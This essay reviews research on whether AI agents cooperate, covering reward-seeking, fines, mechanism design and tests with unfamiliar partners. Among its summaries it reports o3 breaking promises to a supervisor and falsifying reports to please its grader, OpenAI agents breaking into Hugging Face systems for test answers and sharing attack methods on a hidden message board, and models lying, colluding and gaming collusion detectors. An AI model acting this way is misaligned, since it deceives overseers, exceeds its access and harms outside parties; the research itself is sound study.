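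Developers can create similar pressure during training. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, considers rewarding agents on a joint task according to how much each seemed to contribute. Agents would then have a reason to free-ride, exaggerate their own contributions and obscure their work so that others could not take the credit. Anderson thinks that adding another language model to penalise this would not solve the problem, because agents would still gain by doing the same things more subtly. Subtler behaviour would lower p in the formula above.

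One of Anderson's examples partly supports the other side. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, traced Claude's lying and cartel-forming in a simulated vending business to particular kinds of training. The behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out of a later model. Developers, customers and regulators also select agents, and they sometimes reject the one that makes the most money.

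### Do trained models pursue reward?

The arguments about last rounds and large groups assume that an agent trained on reward will go on acting for reward, but it may not. Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high reward, so the agent may learn a habit that has little to do with reward once conditions change. In a well-known example, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level learned to run to the right. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested agents from more than 100 training sequences in over 250 unfamiliar environments and found that salient features drive what agents pursue there. An agent could similarly learn a habit of cooperating or defecting that outlasts the reason for it.

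Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether language models act for reward. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore made the two conflict:

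1. They took versions of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, from early and late in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training.
2. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences.
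3. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish.

The late version broke its promise in 87% of runs when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and in 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A second test, which put pressure on the model to falsify reports, produced a similar pattern.

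The researchers trained these beliefs into the models because a model might disbelieve a statement in its instructions or recognise it as a test. They always set the grader against another authority because a model that learns only what its grader likes may conclude that users like it too.

They also tested four versions of o3 with harmless preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 kinds of coding task, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while its preferences among users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law changed little. The rise was clear on two of the four main tasks and mixed on the other two. To check the method, the researchers tested gpt-oss-120b before and after training that taught it to cheat for reward. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points.

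*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* points out that a reward-seeking model might keep its promises only because it infers that somebody is grading honesty. Training it against misconduct might then change only its beliefs about what gets graded. This is the sceptics' argument about detection, with a grader in place of the other player.

The study is indirect evidence about cooperation, because no second agent had a reward of its own. The researchers also limit their claims to the settings they tested. The broken promise is the closest to direct evidence, since keeping it meant giving up the task. If the result carries over, learning that monitoring had weakened would be enough to make a reward-seeking agent defect, even if it had not yet experienced the weaker monitoring. The same agent should cooperate readily if it believed its grader rewarded the group's result.

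*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) goes further than the study Meinke co-wrote, arguing that today's models are fairly consistently reward-seeking. Meinke cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to get the answers to a test. Training had surely never rewarded that break-in, so the agents must have generalised from pursuing high scores. But according to Anderson, the agents also set up a hidden message board and shared methods of attack. So agents seeking high scores cooperated against an outsider when their scores did not conflict.

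Reinforcement learning may not always make models seek reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. One course project with one model can't show which difference between Olmo and o3 matters, but it is evidence against reward-seeking being inevitable.

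Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to reach a similar hypothesis. A trick that works in one of a hundred environments is reinforced only there, whereas working out what earns reward and doing it is reinforced in all of them. In the model, enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even if it starts out very rare.

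This complicates the optimists' case, because varied partners led the agents in Weis and colleagues' study to cooperate. But those agents met many opponents in one game, while the framework concerns many environments. The framework is also a theory of how traits spread and does not test whether agents cooperate. A cooperative trait could spread in the same way if it were rewarded in most of the training environments.

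### Evidence that would count against the sceptics

Both sides expect agents to cooperate when cooperating brings them more reward, so the useful tests are cases where defecting would bring an agent more and it has enough information to know this. Researchers could apply the method of Højmark and colleagues to a social dilemma, training one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewards the agent's own score and another on documents in which the grader rewards the group's score. If both copies cooperated about equally often, the sceptics would be wrong about that model. It would also count against them if capable agents kept cooperating in an announced last round, or in groups of 100 without fines or reputations. Evidence against the selection argument would have to come from real markets, where restrained agents would need to keep their market share for years while their operators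 were free to replace them.

One result weakly supports this. In the mixed group that Guo and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning the river to its own disadvantage, though it showed no such restraint in the orchard. It may have been willing to accept the disadvantage, or it may have misjudged which actions would benefit it most.

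## The case for relying on the rules of the system, not on the agents

People who hold the third position start from a claim that optimists and sceptics both accept, that agents cooperate when doing so raises their reward. If designers can change the incentives, as road tolls already do for human drivers, an agent can keep maximising its own score and still do what the group needs, and people need to know much less about what it learned in training.

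*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) argues that engineers should build AI systems as economic mechanisms, with payments that make each agent bear the costs it imposes on others. In its method, the system's operator first estimates the smallest payments that lead agents to choose the desired actions, then uses these estimates to steer the system over the long run.

### How large a fine must be

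Take a single round with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose an authority detects each defection with probability q and fines the defector F. Defecting then costs qF on average, and A's expected payoffs are:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **A defects** | 5 − qF | 1 − qF |

If B cooperates, A does better by cooperating when 3 > 5 − qF, which means qF > 2. If B defects, A does better by cooperating when 0 > 1 − qF, which means qF > 1. So when qF exceeds 2, A does better by cooperating whatever B does. If the authority catches one defection in four (q = 1/4), the fine F must exceed 8.

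A smaller fine can remove fear as a reason to defect but leave greed. At qF = 1.5, A does better to cooperate if the other player defects (0 instead of −0.5), but still gains by defecting if the other cooperates (3.5 instead of 3). Each player then prefers to defect while the other cooperates.

This calculation doesn't include later rounds, so a large enough fine works in cases where sceptics expect defection, such as between strangers, in a last round that everybody knows about, or on an agent with a short time horizon. It also works in large groups. In the public goods game, a player in a group of 100 gains 9.8 by keeping all 10 units. The gain stays below 10 however large the group, so an expected fine of 10 is enough for any number of players.

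The rule fails when detection is weak. If the authority catches one defection in twenty, the fine must exceed 40, and if it catches one in a hundred, the fine must exceed 200. Few owners could pay that in a game where the best possible round earns 5. If the most an owner can lose is 20, no announced fine will deter defection unless the authority catches more than one defection in ten. Agents can also lower q. A fine of 9 is enough when q is 0.25, but an agent that learns to halve its chance of detection faces an expected fine of 1.125, so it again gains by defecting.

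False alarms make this worse. If the authority also fines cooperators by mistake with probability w, cooperation requires (q − w)F > 2. With q at 0.1 and w at 0.05, the fine must exceed 40, and at that level a cooperator loses 2 points a round on average to undeserved fines. Unless the authority returns the fines, that leaves 1 point of the original 3, the same as when everybody defects.

In simulations, researchers can avoid the detection problem. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a simulation in which pricing agents received a penalty whenever they charged more than the market average. Collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. But the researchers had written the penalty into the agents' learning rule, and a regulator usually can't do that to a firm's software.

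### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of mechanism other than fines, using language models told to maximise their own points. The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning, the much older GPT-4o and a small open model, Qwen3-30B. They played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game (one player decides whether to invest with another, who can keep the proceeds) and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and gain by slightly undercutting the other.

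Under repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners changed every round, but each player saw its new partner's record. A fuller version of the record also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.

A mediator is a third party that players can let decide for them, following a plan that is public. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the plan could be to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for any player who delegates alone. If player B delegates, player A gets 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting for itself. If B doesn't delegate, A loses nothing by delegating, because the mediator defects on A's behalf.

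A contract moves points between players depending on what they do. If a lone defector must give the other player 3 points, exploiting a cooperator brings 2 points instead of 5, and cooperating with a defector brings 3 instead of 0, so cooperation is the better choice whatever the other player does. The transfer also compensates the victim, which a fine alone would not do.

The researchers let the models write the mediators' plans and the contracts. Each player proposed one, the players voted, and then each decided whether to use the winning proposal. The scores below are averages over the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everybody defects and 1 is the payoff if everybody cooperates.

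| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection for higher earners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

For the last column, the researchers simulated users who gradually switch to whichever model earns more, though they could not do this sensibly for reputation. Without a mechanism, this switching removed what little cooperation there was, which fits the sceptics' argument about operators. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it removed the models that handled the mechanism badly. Competition between operators can therefore help or harm cooperation, depending on the rules. However, the simulated users could choose only among six existing models, whereas a competitor in a real market would try to build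 an agent that beats the mechanism.

Reputation worked surprisingly badly. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history, so a good record brought an agent very little benefit. The COOPER agents that Song and colleagues trained learned to cooperate through reputation, though under an odd norm. A mechanism may therefore work only with agents that have learned to use it.

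Tewolde and colleagues also prove that the cooperative outcome can be an equilibrium under mediators and contracts. The same is true under repetition and the fuller reputation system if another round is likely enough. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so only the experiment shows which outcome the agents reach.

Contracts produced the highest average payoff in the mixed population, but the gains were unequal. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o averaged 0.45. Contracts and mediators were also perfectly enforced. Every payment went through and no player could disguise its action, so q was in effect 1. The researchers warn that the same tools could support collusion.

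### Published sanctions in a simulated market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested detection and fines under imperfect enforcement in a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, sold two products. Such firms can collude without any agreement if each takes one product and leaves the other to its rival. To deter collusion, the probability of detection times the loss from sanctions must be at least as large as the extra profit from colluding, a condition with the same form as qF > 2.

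The market ran 90 times under each of three regimes. In one, the firms simply maximised profit. In another, their written instructions banned collusion. In the last, a public file listed the possible violations and the consequences of each. After every round, a program checked output for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product or both firms changing output in step. Firms that it flagged received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and finally a suspension. They could earn credits towards a lower fine by competing again.

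| | No rules | Written ban | Published sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average level of collusion, from 0 to 4 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The sanctions reduced collusion in all six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, including each model with a copy of itself. The written ban made little difference overall, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it.

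Across the 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine runs had no enforcement at all. The threat of sanctions did not stop many firms from setting off the detector, and there were almost five fines a run on average. The detector and the researchers' collusion score both relied on how concentrated and specialised production was, so a firm could have lowered its score by avoiding those patterns while finding another way to keep prices up. The 16% fall in profit suggests that collusion did fall, but the fines themselves may account for some of the lost profit. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that firms could learn to game fixed thresholds. Suspending one of two firms also leaves its rival with a monopoly.

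Fines deter an agent only if they reduce something it is trying to increase. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) built a simulated town in which Grok agents could steal, attack each other and burn down buildings. In one of their studies, a single agent committed at least 86% of the crimes in every run and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. The researchers attribute this agent's dominance to its prompt, so a profit-maximising agent might respond differently, but the result shows that a sanction may have no effect on an agent with other aims.

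Blocking the actions worked better. When the system checked each action before it took effect and refused the forbidden ones, no crimes occurred in any run, and the system refused 341 attempts over 18 runs. The size of the fine then doesn't matter, because the agent never gains from defecting. But a program can block only what it can recognise, such as a theft, and it has no reliable way to tell whether a message is misleading. The three researchers helped design the technology they were testing, although they registered their plans in advance and published their code and data.

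### A separate economy for agents

Fines and reputations don't work against an owner who can delete a punished agent and start a new one under another name. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes infrastructure to deal with this, as part of a larger plan for markets in which agents trade with each other. All seven authors, including Leibo, work at Google DeepMind.

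Tomašev and his co-authors call such a set of markets a sandbox economy, and its permeability is how much it and the human economy affect each other. They suggest partial separation, for example by giving agents their own currency and controlling its exchange for ordinary money, because a fully open economy could spread a crash within seconds, while a completely sealed one would be useless to people who want agents to book real hotels. They expect a large and very permeable agent economy to emerge by accident if nobody intervenes. No single company or government controls how permeable it becomes, so separating it is itself a collective-action problem.

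Inside the sandbox, auctions would allocate scarce resources such as computing power. Every user's agent would start with the same budget, an idea from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The aim is that no user would prefer another's purchases and leftover money to their own. Agents could also trade concessions. If two agents want the same holiday accommodation, one could accept payment to give way and spend the money on something its user cares about more.

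Each agent would have a permanent cryptographic identifier. A marketplace could sign a record of an agent's completed sales, the agent would store it, and a future buyer could check the signature. The buyer would still have to trust the marketplace. Regulators could revoke these credentials and exclude an agent from trading. Some transactions would require proof that a unique human is behind the agent, to stop one person from claiming many shares of a common resource through invented identities.

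Supervision would have three levels. Automated overseers would monitor transactions, a second set of programs could freeze suspicious ones and collect evidence, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. In terms of the fine calculation, most of this is meant to raise q and make sure the right owner pays F.

Nobody has tested the whole design, and Tomašev and colleagues recommend small pilots first, such as a city's fleet of delivery vehicles. They also concede that equal budgets won't make users equal, because a more capable agent will bid better with the same money.

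*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested whether language-model agents report their preferences truthfully under rules for matching people to places, such as pupils to schools. The agents misreported heavily under the Boston mechanism, which can reward people for misstating their preferences. They were more truthful under deferred acceptance than under a variant that offers some reward for misreporting. The study concludes that agents may misunderstand such rules less often than people do, and that publishing the theory behind a rule could help agents act as its designer intended. This makes a well-designed rule more dependable with agents than with people, but agents will also exploit a badly designed one more fully.

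### Programs that learn to make rules

Designers could also train a program to find good rules. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained a "planner" to set income taxes in a small simulated economy. Workers with different levels of skill gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses for income. The planner set the tax rates at the start of each of ten simulated years, and each worker received an equal share of the revenue. Both the workers and the planner learned by reinforcement learning. Because every tax change altered the workers' rewards, the researchers let the workers adapt to random taxes before the planner began learning.

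With four workers, the planner improved one measure of welfare by 8% compared with a standard formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez, and a second measure, equality multiplied by productivity, by 12%. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. The workers learned to avoid tax by moving income between years so that more of it fell into low-rate brackets. The planner still outperformed the formula, but the researchers said their results were not ready for use in real policy.

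Two later projects tried the idea on people and on language models. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), groups of four people received money from a shared pool and decided how much to return. Returned money grew before the next round. When everyone received equal shares, people kept the money and the pool usually ran out. When shares depended on what each person had just returned, those who fell behind received less and less until they dropped out. The researchers trained a planner on neural networks that imitated earlier players, with the players' total takings as its reward. In games with new human players, it produced a surplus about 150% greater than the best simple rule did, with less inequality. It cut off people who returned little, but soon let them back in.

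Koster and colleagues then developed a simpler rule that performed about as well as the planner and was more popular with players. This makes the approach easier to defend, because people can inspect a simple rule before they accept it. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) also turns a trained planner into readable rules, in this case for simulated networks. The rules are based on the available resources and each participant's number of connections.

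In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced both the planner and up to 100 workers with copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. The planner's taxes came within 10% to 35% of the best result from Saez's approach. Letting workers elect the rule-maker evidently doesn't ensure that the rules serve everyone. When workers elected the planner each year in a group of three, two kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off.

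A planner is itself a reward-optimising agent, and the reward someone chooses for it can decide which rules look best. In Zheng and colleagues' simulations, the Saez taxes always beat a simplified version of US federal taxes on the first measure of welfare, but often lost to it on equality multiplied by productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the results depend on this choice, and that they assume people can respond only through the actions the simulation allows. If the reward leaves out something people care about, a planner that is better at maximising it may sacrifice more of what was left out. Zheng and colleagues also warn that someone could manipulate a future version to increase inequality and hide this behind the system's results.

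### Gaps in the rules, and who enforces them

No set of rules covers every case. The workers who moved income between tax years followed the tax rules but defeated part of their purpose. Human contracts have gaps too, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite the argument that contracts work anyway because courts and shared norms fill in what the parties left out. An agent that only maximises a score has no reason to respect a rule's purpose in cases the wording doesn't cover. Anyone who relies on rules therefore still depends on the agents' dispositions in those cases.

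More capable agents will probably find more of these cases. Tomašev and his co-authors expect owners of the most powerful agents to find regulatory loopholes faster than people or weaker agents can respond. Supporters of the third position can reply that rule-makers also learn, as the AI Economist's planner did. But that planner could run its economy through millions of simulated years before anyone depended on its taxes. A city or a market regulator has to discover gaps in its rules while those gaps harm real people.

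Someone must also have authority over all the participants. The operator of a single marketplace can impose conditions on every agent that trades there, and existing law gives courts and regulators power over many of the agents' owners. When the participants belong to companies in different countries, there may be no body with authority over all of them. Agents that expect to do better outside a system of fines have a reason to stay out of it.

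The authority that enforces the rules can itself defect. In another of their studies, Hyland-Wood and his co-authors divided the agents among three organisations and let one of them host the enforcement system. There were no crimes while the host was honest, but when it cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against others. The other organisations' agents kept filing complaints, but none proposed expelling the cheating organisation's agents, although they could have. A shared record that every organisation checked for itself prevented both the crimes and the false convictions in all ten runs, but the agents had no means of attacking the record.

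## Does learned cooperation hold with new partners and in new settings?

Optimists and sceptics agree that some agents have learned to cooperate in small games, but they disagree about what this implies for agents at work. Weis and colleagues found mutual cooperation between agents that had trained together on one game, but a firm that buys an agent will run it with unfamiliar partners in uncontrolled conditions. People who would rather rely on rules also need to know whether cooperation holds there, because the rules don't cover every case.

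Conditions can change in four ways between testing an agent and using it to run a shared system. The agent may meet a partner it didn't train with, the payoffs may change (a shortage can make defecting more profitable, for example), more agents may join, and real money or safety may depend on the result. Researchers have tested agents most thoroughly with new partners and have hardly tested them with real stakes.

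### Putting agents among strangers

A maker of self-driving cars doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* to explain why a score from training is not enough. Their test suite, Melting Pot, had 21 multiplayer video games, including Cleanup and several versions of the apple orchard, and more than 80 test scenarios. A test has three steps:

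1. Researchers train a population of agents together in one of the games.
2. They separately train a "background population" to behave in chosen ways. One such agent in Cleanup cleans the river only if others are cleaning. The agents under test never meet these players in training.
3. They put members of the first population among the background players, with learning switched off, and record the rewards.

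When the tested agents are in the majority, the scenario shows whether their cooperation continues with a few outsiders present, and when they are in the minority, it shows whether a newcomer can learn the local conventions. Another version uses copies of a single agent in every place to show what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

Melting Pot's main score is the per-capita return of the tested agents, meaning their average total reward. This can be misleading because it leaves out the background players they are tested with. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that defects against a cooperative background player scores 5 and leaves its partner with 0, while a cooperator and its partner each score 3. The main score therefore favours the defector. Leibo and his co-authors suggest also measuring the background players' return, as a hint of how the agents might affect people.

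One of the early results still matters. The researchers trained three kinds of learning agent, each with and without rewards shared among the players. In two of the games, two kinds of shared-reward agent did about as well in training as the ordinary versions, but with unfamiliar players their scores were much closer to those of random play. They had practised only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. Training with a shared reward can therefore leave agents unprepared for players outside their team. It did help in Cleanup, where only the agents with a shared reward learned to do significantly better than random play.

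An agent can also score well with strangers without cooperating. In 2023, 23 teams entered a Melting Pot contest with 51 scenarios they had not seen. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the results using the organisers' notes on what each scenario demanded, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. The leading entries stood out mainly in scenarios that needed none of these, and some low-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and conventions. The winner was a program written by hand for the particular games. The notes were so patchy that the analysis could use only seven of the sixteen demands, so its profiles of individual entries are rough.

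By November 2026, training methods had improved, at least for agents with the same goal. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) tested agents in a foraging task with new partners, new goal locations, or both. Agents trained on varied layouts coped with new locations but did worse with new partners. Only a method that varied both partners and layouts in training handled both changes at once, and agents trained on varied layouts alone got about half its score. But nobody in this task could gain by defecting. The agents failed to coordinate because they had developed private conventions.

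Testing for private conventions takes fairly little work. Ideally, several teams would each program the same method from scratch and pair up their agents. Most researchers instead run one program several times from different random starting points and pair the resulting agents. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) compared the two approaches and found no meaningful difference.

### The Concordia contest

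Language-model agents can talk to strangers, which ought to help. The most detailed test comes from a contest held in late 2024, which Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) reported in December 2025 in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Concordia is a text-based simulator in which a "game master" program describes the situation, reads what each agent tries to do and decides what happens. The contest used five settings:

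- **Reality show:** contestants discuss strategy, then play the prisoner's dilemma and similar games.
- **Pub coordination:** friends try to end up in the same pub, although they have different favourites and a pub may turn out to be closed.
- **Haggling:** merchants bargain over prices for several rounds.
- **Labour action:** workers can strike for higher wages, or keep earning while the others strike.
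- **State formation:** the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to keep their own villagers on side.

There were 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Every entry ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed on the code around it, such as memory and planning steps. They developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested them on 14 others, which changed the time, place, co-players and number of players. As in Melting Pot, copies of an agent were sometimes the majority of players and sometimes the minority. Finally, the best entries played each other.

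Smith and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 0 was the lowest possible result in a scenario and 1 the highest, and the average was 0.426. They ranked the entries with Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Other ranking methods gave the same top three. Only five entries did clearly better than a simple baseline the organisers called the "rational agent".

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the abilities they thought it required. Scores were ten to twenty percentage points lower where agents needed to persuade others, negotiate, coordinate, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour. The best entries differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion. The weakest entries were notably bad at discouraging antisocial behaviour. The logs also showed agents that lost track of their task, made selfish choices or departed from the strategy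 in their own code.

The difficulty of enforcing norms is a problem for the optimists, whose theory relies on partners who penalise defection. An agent can be willing to strike and still achieve nothing if it can't persuade its colleagues to join or deter them from going back to work.

It is less clear how far these results apply to current agents. Gemma 2 was a modest model even at the time, and several participants reported much higher scores on the public scenarios, so some entries had probably been fitted too closely to those. More importantly, the organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent would do well for itself only by finding gains for everyone. The contest therefore measured skill at cooperating much more than willingness to give something up, and even a perfect score need not persuade a sceptic. The orchard experiment by Guo and colleagues better tests that willingness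 in a strong model, and in it even teams of Claude Opus 5.5 eventually stripped the trees.

### Changing the payoffs

Melting Pot tests agents with new partners in the same game. In the original suite, an agent trained on one game couldn't be moved to another, because the observations and actions may differ between games. Language models can read the rules of any game, so most of the evidence on new payoffs comes from them.

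Much of the research on this question starts from GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) runs it with groups of three and five agents, who play fishermen and alternate between choosing their catches and discussing them for up to twelve simulated months. *Theory of Scene* (2026) gives the rules for the fish stock. The lake holds up to 100 units of fish, and all the agents choose their catches at the same time. The remaining fish then double, up to the same limit, and the fishery collapses if fewer than 5 units remain.

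Five agents can therefore take 10 units each every month, because the remaining 50 double to 100. Suppose one of them takes 20, once. Only 40 units are left, they grow back to 80, and from then on the group can take only 40 a month, or 8 each. The greedy agent has gained 10 and loses 2 in every later month, so it comes out ahead if fewer than five months remain. In a group of n, the gain is 50/n and the monthly loss is 50/n², which means that taking a double share pays whenever fewer than n months remain. With twelve agents it would pay from the very first month. (This assumes that the others share the smaller catch equally and don't retaliate.)

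*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) reports that larger commercial models in the 2024 study sustained the resource more often than smaller models, which tended to exhaust it.

Later studies changed the conditions of such games, and cooperation often failed. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gave four agents a similar pool. Agents with equal power kept it nearly full, but the more unequal their power, the earlier and more often it collapsed. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents could write laws for their fishery as short programs and vote on them. They proposed laws that would have saved the group, including some to expel members, but voted those laws down.

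*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open models in six games, usually with two groups of five players and five rounds. In the "weakest-link" game, everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort in the group, so an agent that expects the others to work hard earns less by slacking. The models came close to the best group outcome 64% of the time. They did so only 2.4% of the time in the public goods game, where a player earns more by slacking, and 0.5% of the time in a common-pool game. Cooperation in one game is therefore a poor guide to cooperation in another, unless the payoffs reward it similarly.

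Telling a model about its partner doesn't reliably make it cooperate. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told models how similar their co-players were to them, on the idea that an agent can expect a near-copy of itself to make the same choice. Cooperation remained hardest to achieve in public goods games. Gemini contributed at high rates once the stated similarity reached 60%, but Claude stopped cooperating altogether.

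### Do models that reason at length contribute less?

Owners also replace the agent itself, usually with a more capable model. Two studies from 2025 suggested that this could make cooperation worse.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared models that answer directly with versions that reason at length first. They used a single round of the public goods game, again with a doubled pot, in which each of four players gave either all its money or none. These are the shares of 100 trials in which the model gave:

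| Models compared | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its "Thinking" version | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 99% | 93% |

The paired models may differ in more than the amount of reasoning, so a second test gives better evidence. Li and Shirado had GPT-4o itself reason through a series of steps before deciding. With fifteen steps, it cooperated in 33% of trials.

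The same study also put GPT-4o and o1 agents in groups of four, in varying proportions, for ten rounds, without telling them how many rounds there would be. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 earned 740. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o started at 95% cooperation and o1 at 20%. Their rates moved closer together, but the group's overall rate settled below 50%. Within mixed groups o1 earned more than GPT-4o, although groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. An owner comparing the two models within one group would therefore pick o1, and sceptics expect competition between operators to create this kind of pressure towards less cooperative agents.

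*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested groups of seven agents over fifteen rounds. Each agent had 20 tokens a round to keep or contribute, and could join a group whose members could reward or punish each other at their own expense. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that people gave in the experiment this one was based on. GPT-4o averaged 13.7. The reasoning model o1-mini averaged 5.4, and gave 5 tokens or fewer 69% of the time.

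In the same study, however, OpenAI's o3-mini contributed more on average as its reasoning effort increased, from 9.3 tokens at the lowest of three levels to 11.1 at the middle level and 12.6 at the highest. The last figure comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence of a trend, but the result still makes it harder to blame reasoning itself for low contributions.

The larger and more recent study by Kumar and colleagues found no clear difference between reasoning and standard versions of models. Across its six games, the reasoning versions were on average no further from the best group outcome. Asking a model to think step by step had no effect, but asking it to consider what the other players were thinking helped a little. The study covered only open models of up to 70 billion parameters, and its estimate for reasoning versions is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either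 direction.

These results don't have to conflict. In a single round, a player earns more by keeping the money, but contributing can earn more when players meet again or can punish each other. Reasoning may therefore make agents follow their incentives more closely, whether that means cooperating less or more. This explanation is only a guess, and the models with the largest drops are now well out of date.

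Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also found that every model rewarded others more often than it punished them, and GPT-4o never punished at all. The people in the original experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave. Rewards kept contributions up among similar models, but it is less clear whether they would restrain a determined free-rider.

### Adding agents

A test with four agents can miss a failure that appears with 64. In the commons game that Willis and colleagues used, strategies written by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did well in groups of four, whatever the mix of selfish and group-minded instructions. In groups of 64, they reached only half the possible welfare even when every agent had been told to serve the group. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini kept welfare high in groups of up to 256 as long as all the instructions were group-minded. Size alone therefore doesn't destroy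 cooperation, but it does make a selfish majority more damaging.

For agents that learn by trial and error, how many partners each one has may affect cooperation more than the size of the population. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) placed 32 learning agents in networks where each played a repeated prisoner's dilemma only with its neighbours. The benefit of cooperation was five times its cost, and each agent could see only its partner's last move. In randomly wired networks, most runs ended in complete mutual defection once the chance of a link between any two agents passed 20%, or about six neighbours each. Agents cooperated more in sparser networks.

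When agents could choose their partners but see only one past move, revealing identities cut mutual cooperation to less than 30% of encounters. Son and colleagues explain that defectors could then pick out the agents that always cooperate and avoid the ones that retaliate. This drop mostly disappeared when agents could see five or ten past moves. Weis and colleagues also found that cooperation collapsed when they told agents whom they were facing, though for a different reason.

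### Real stakes

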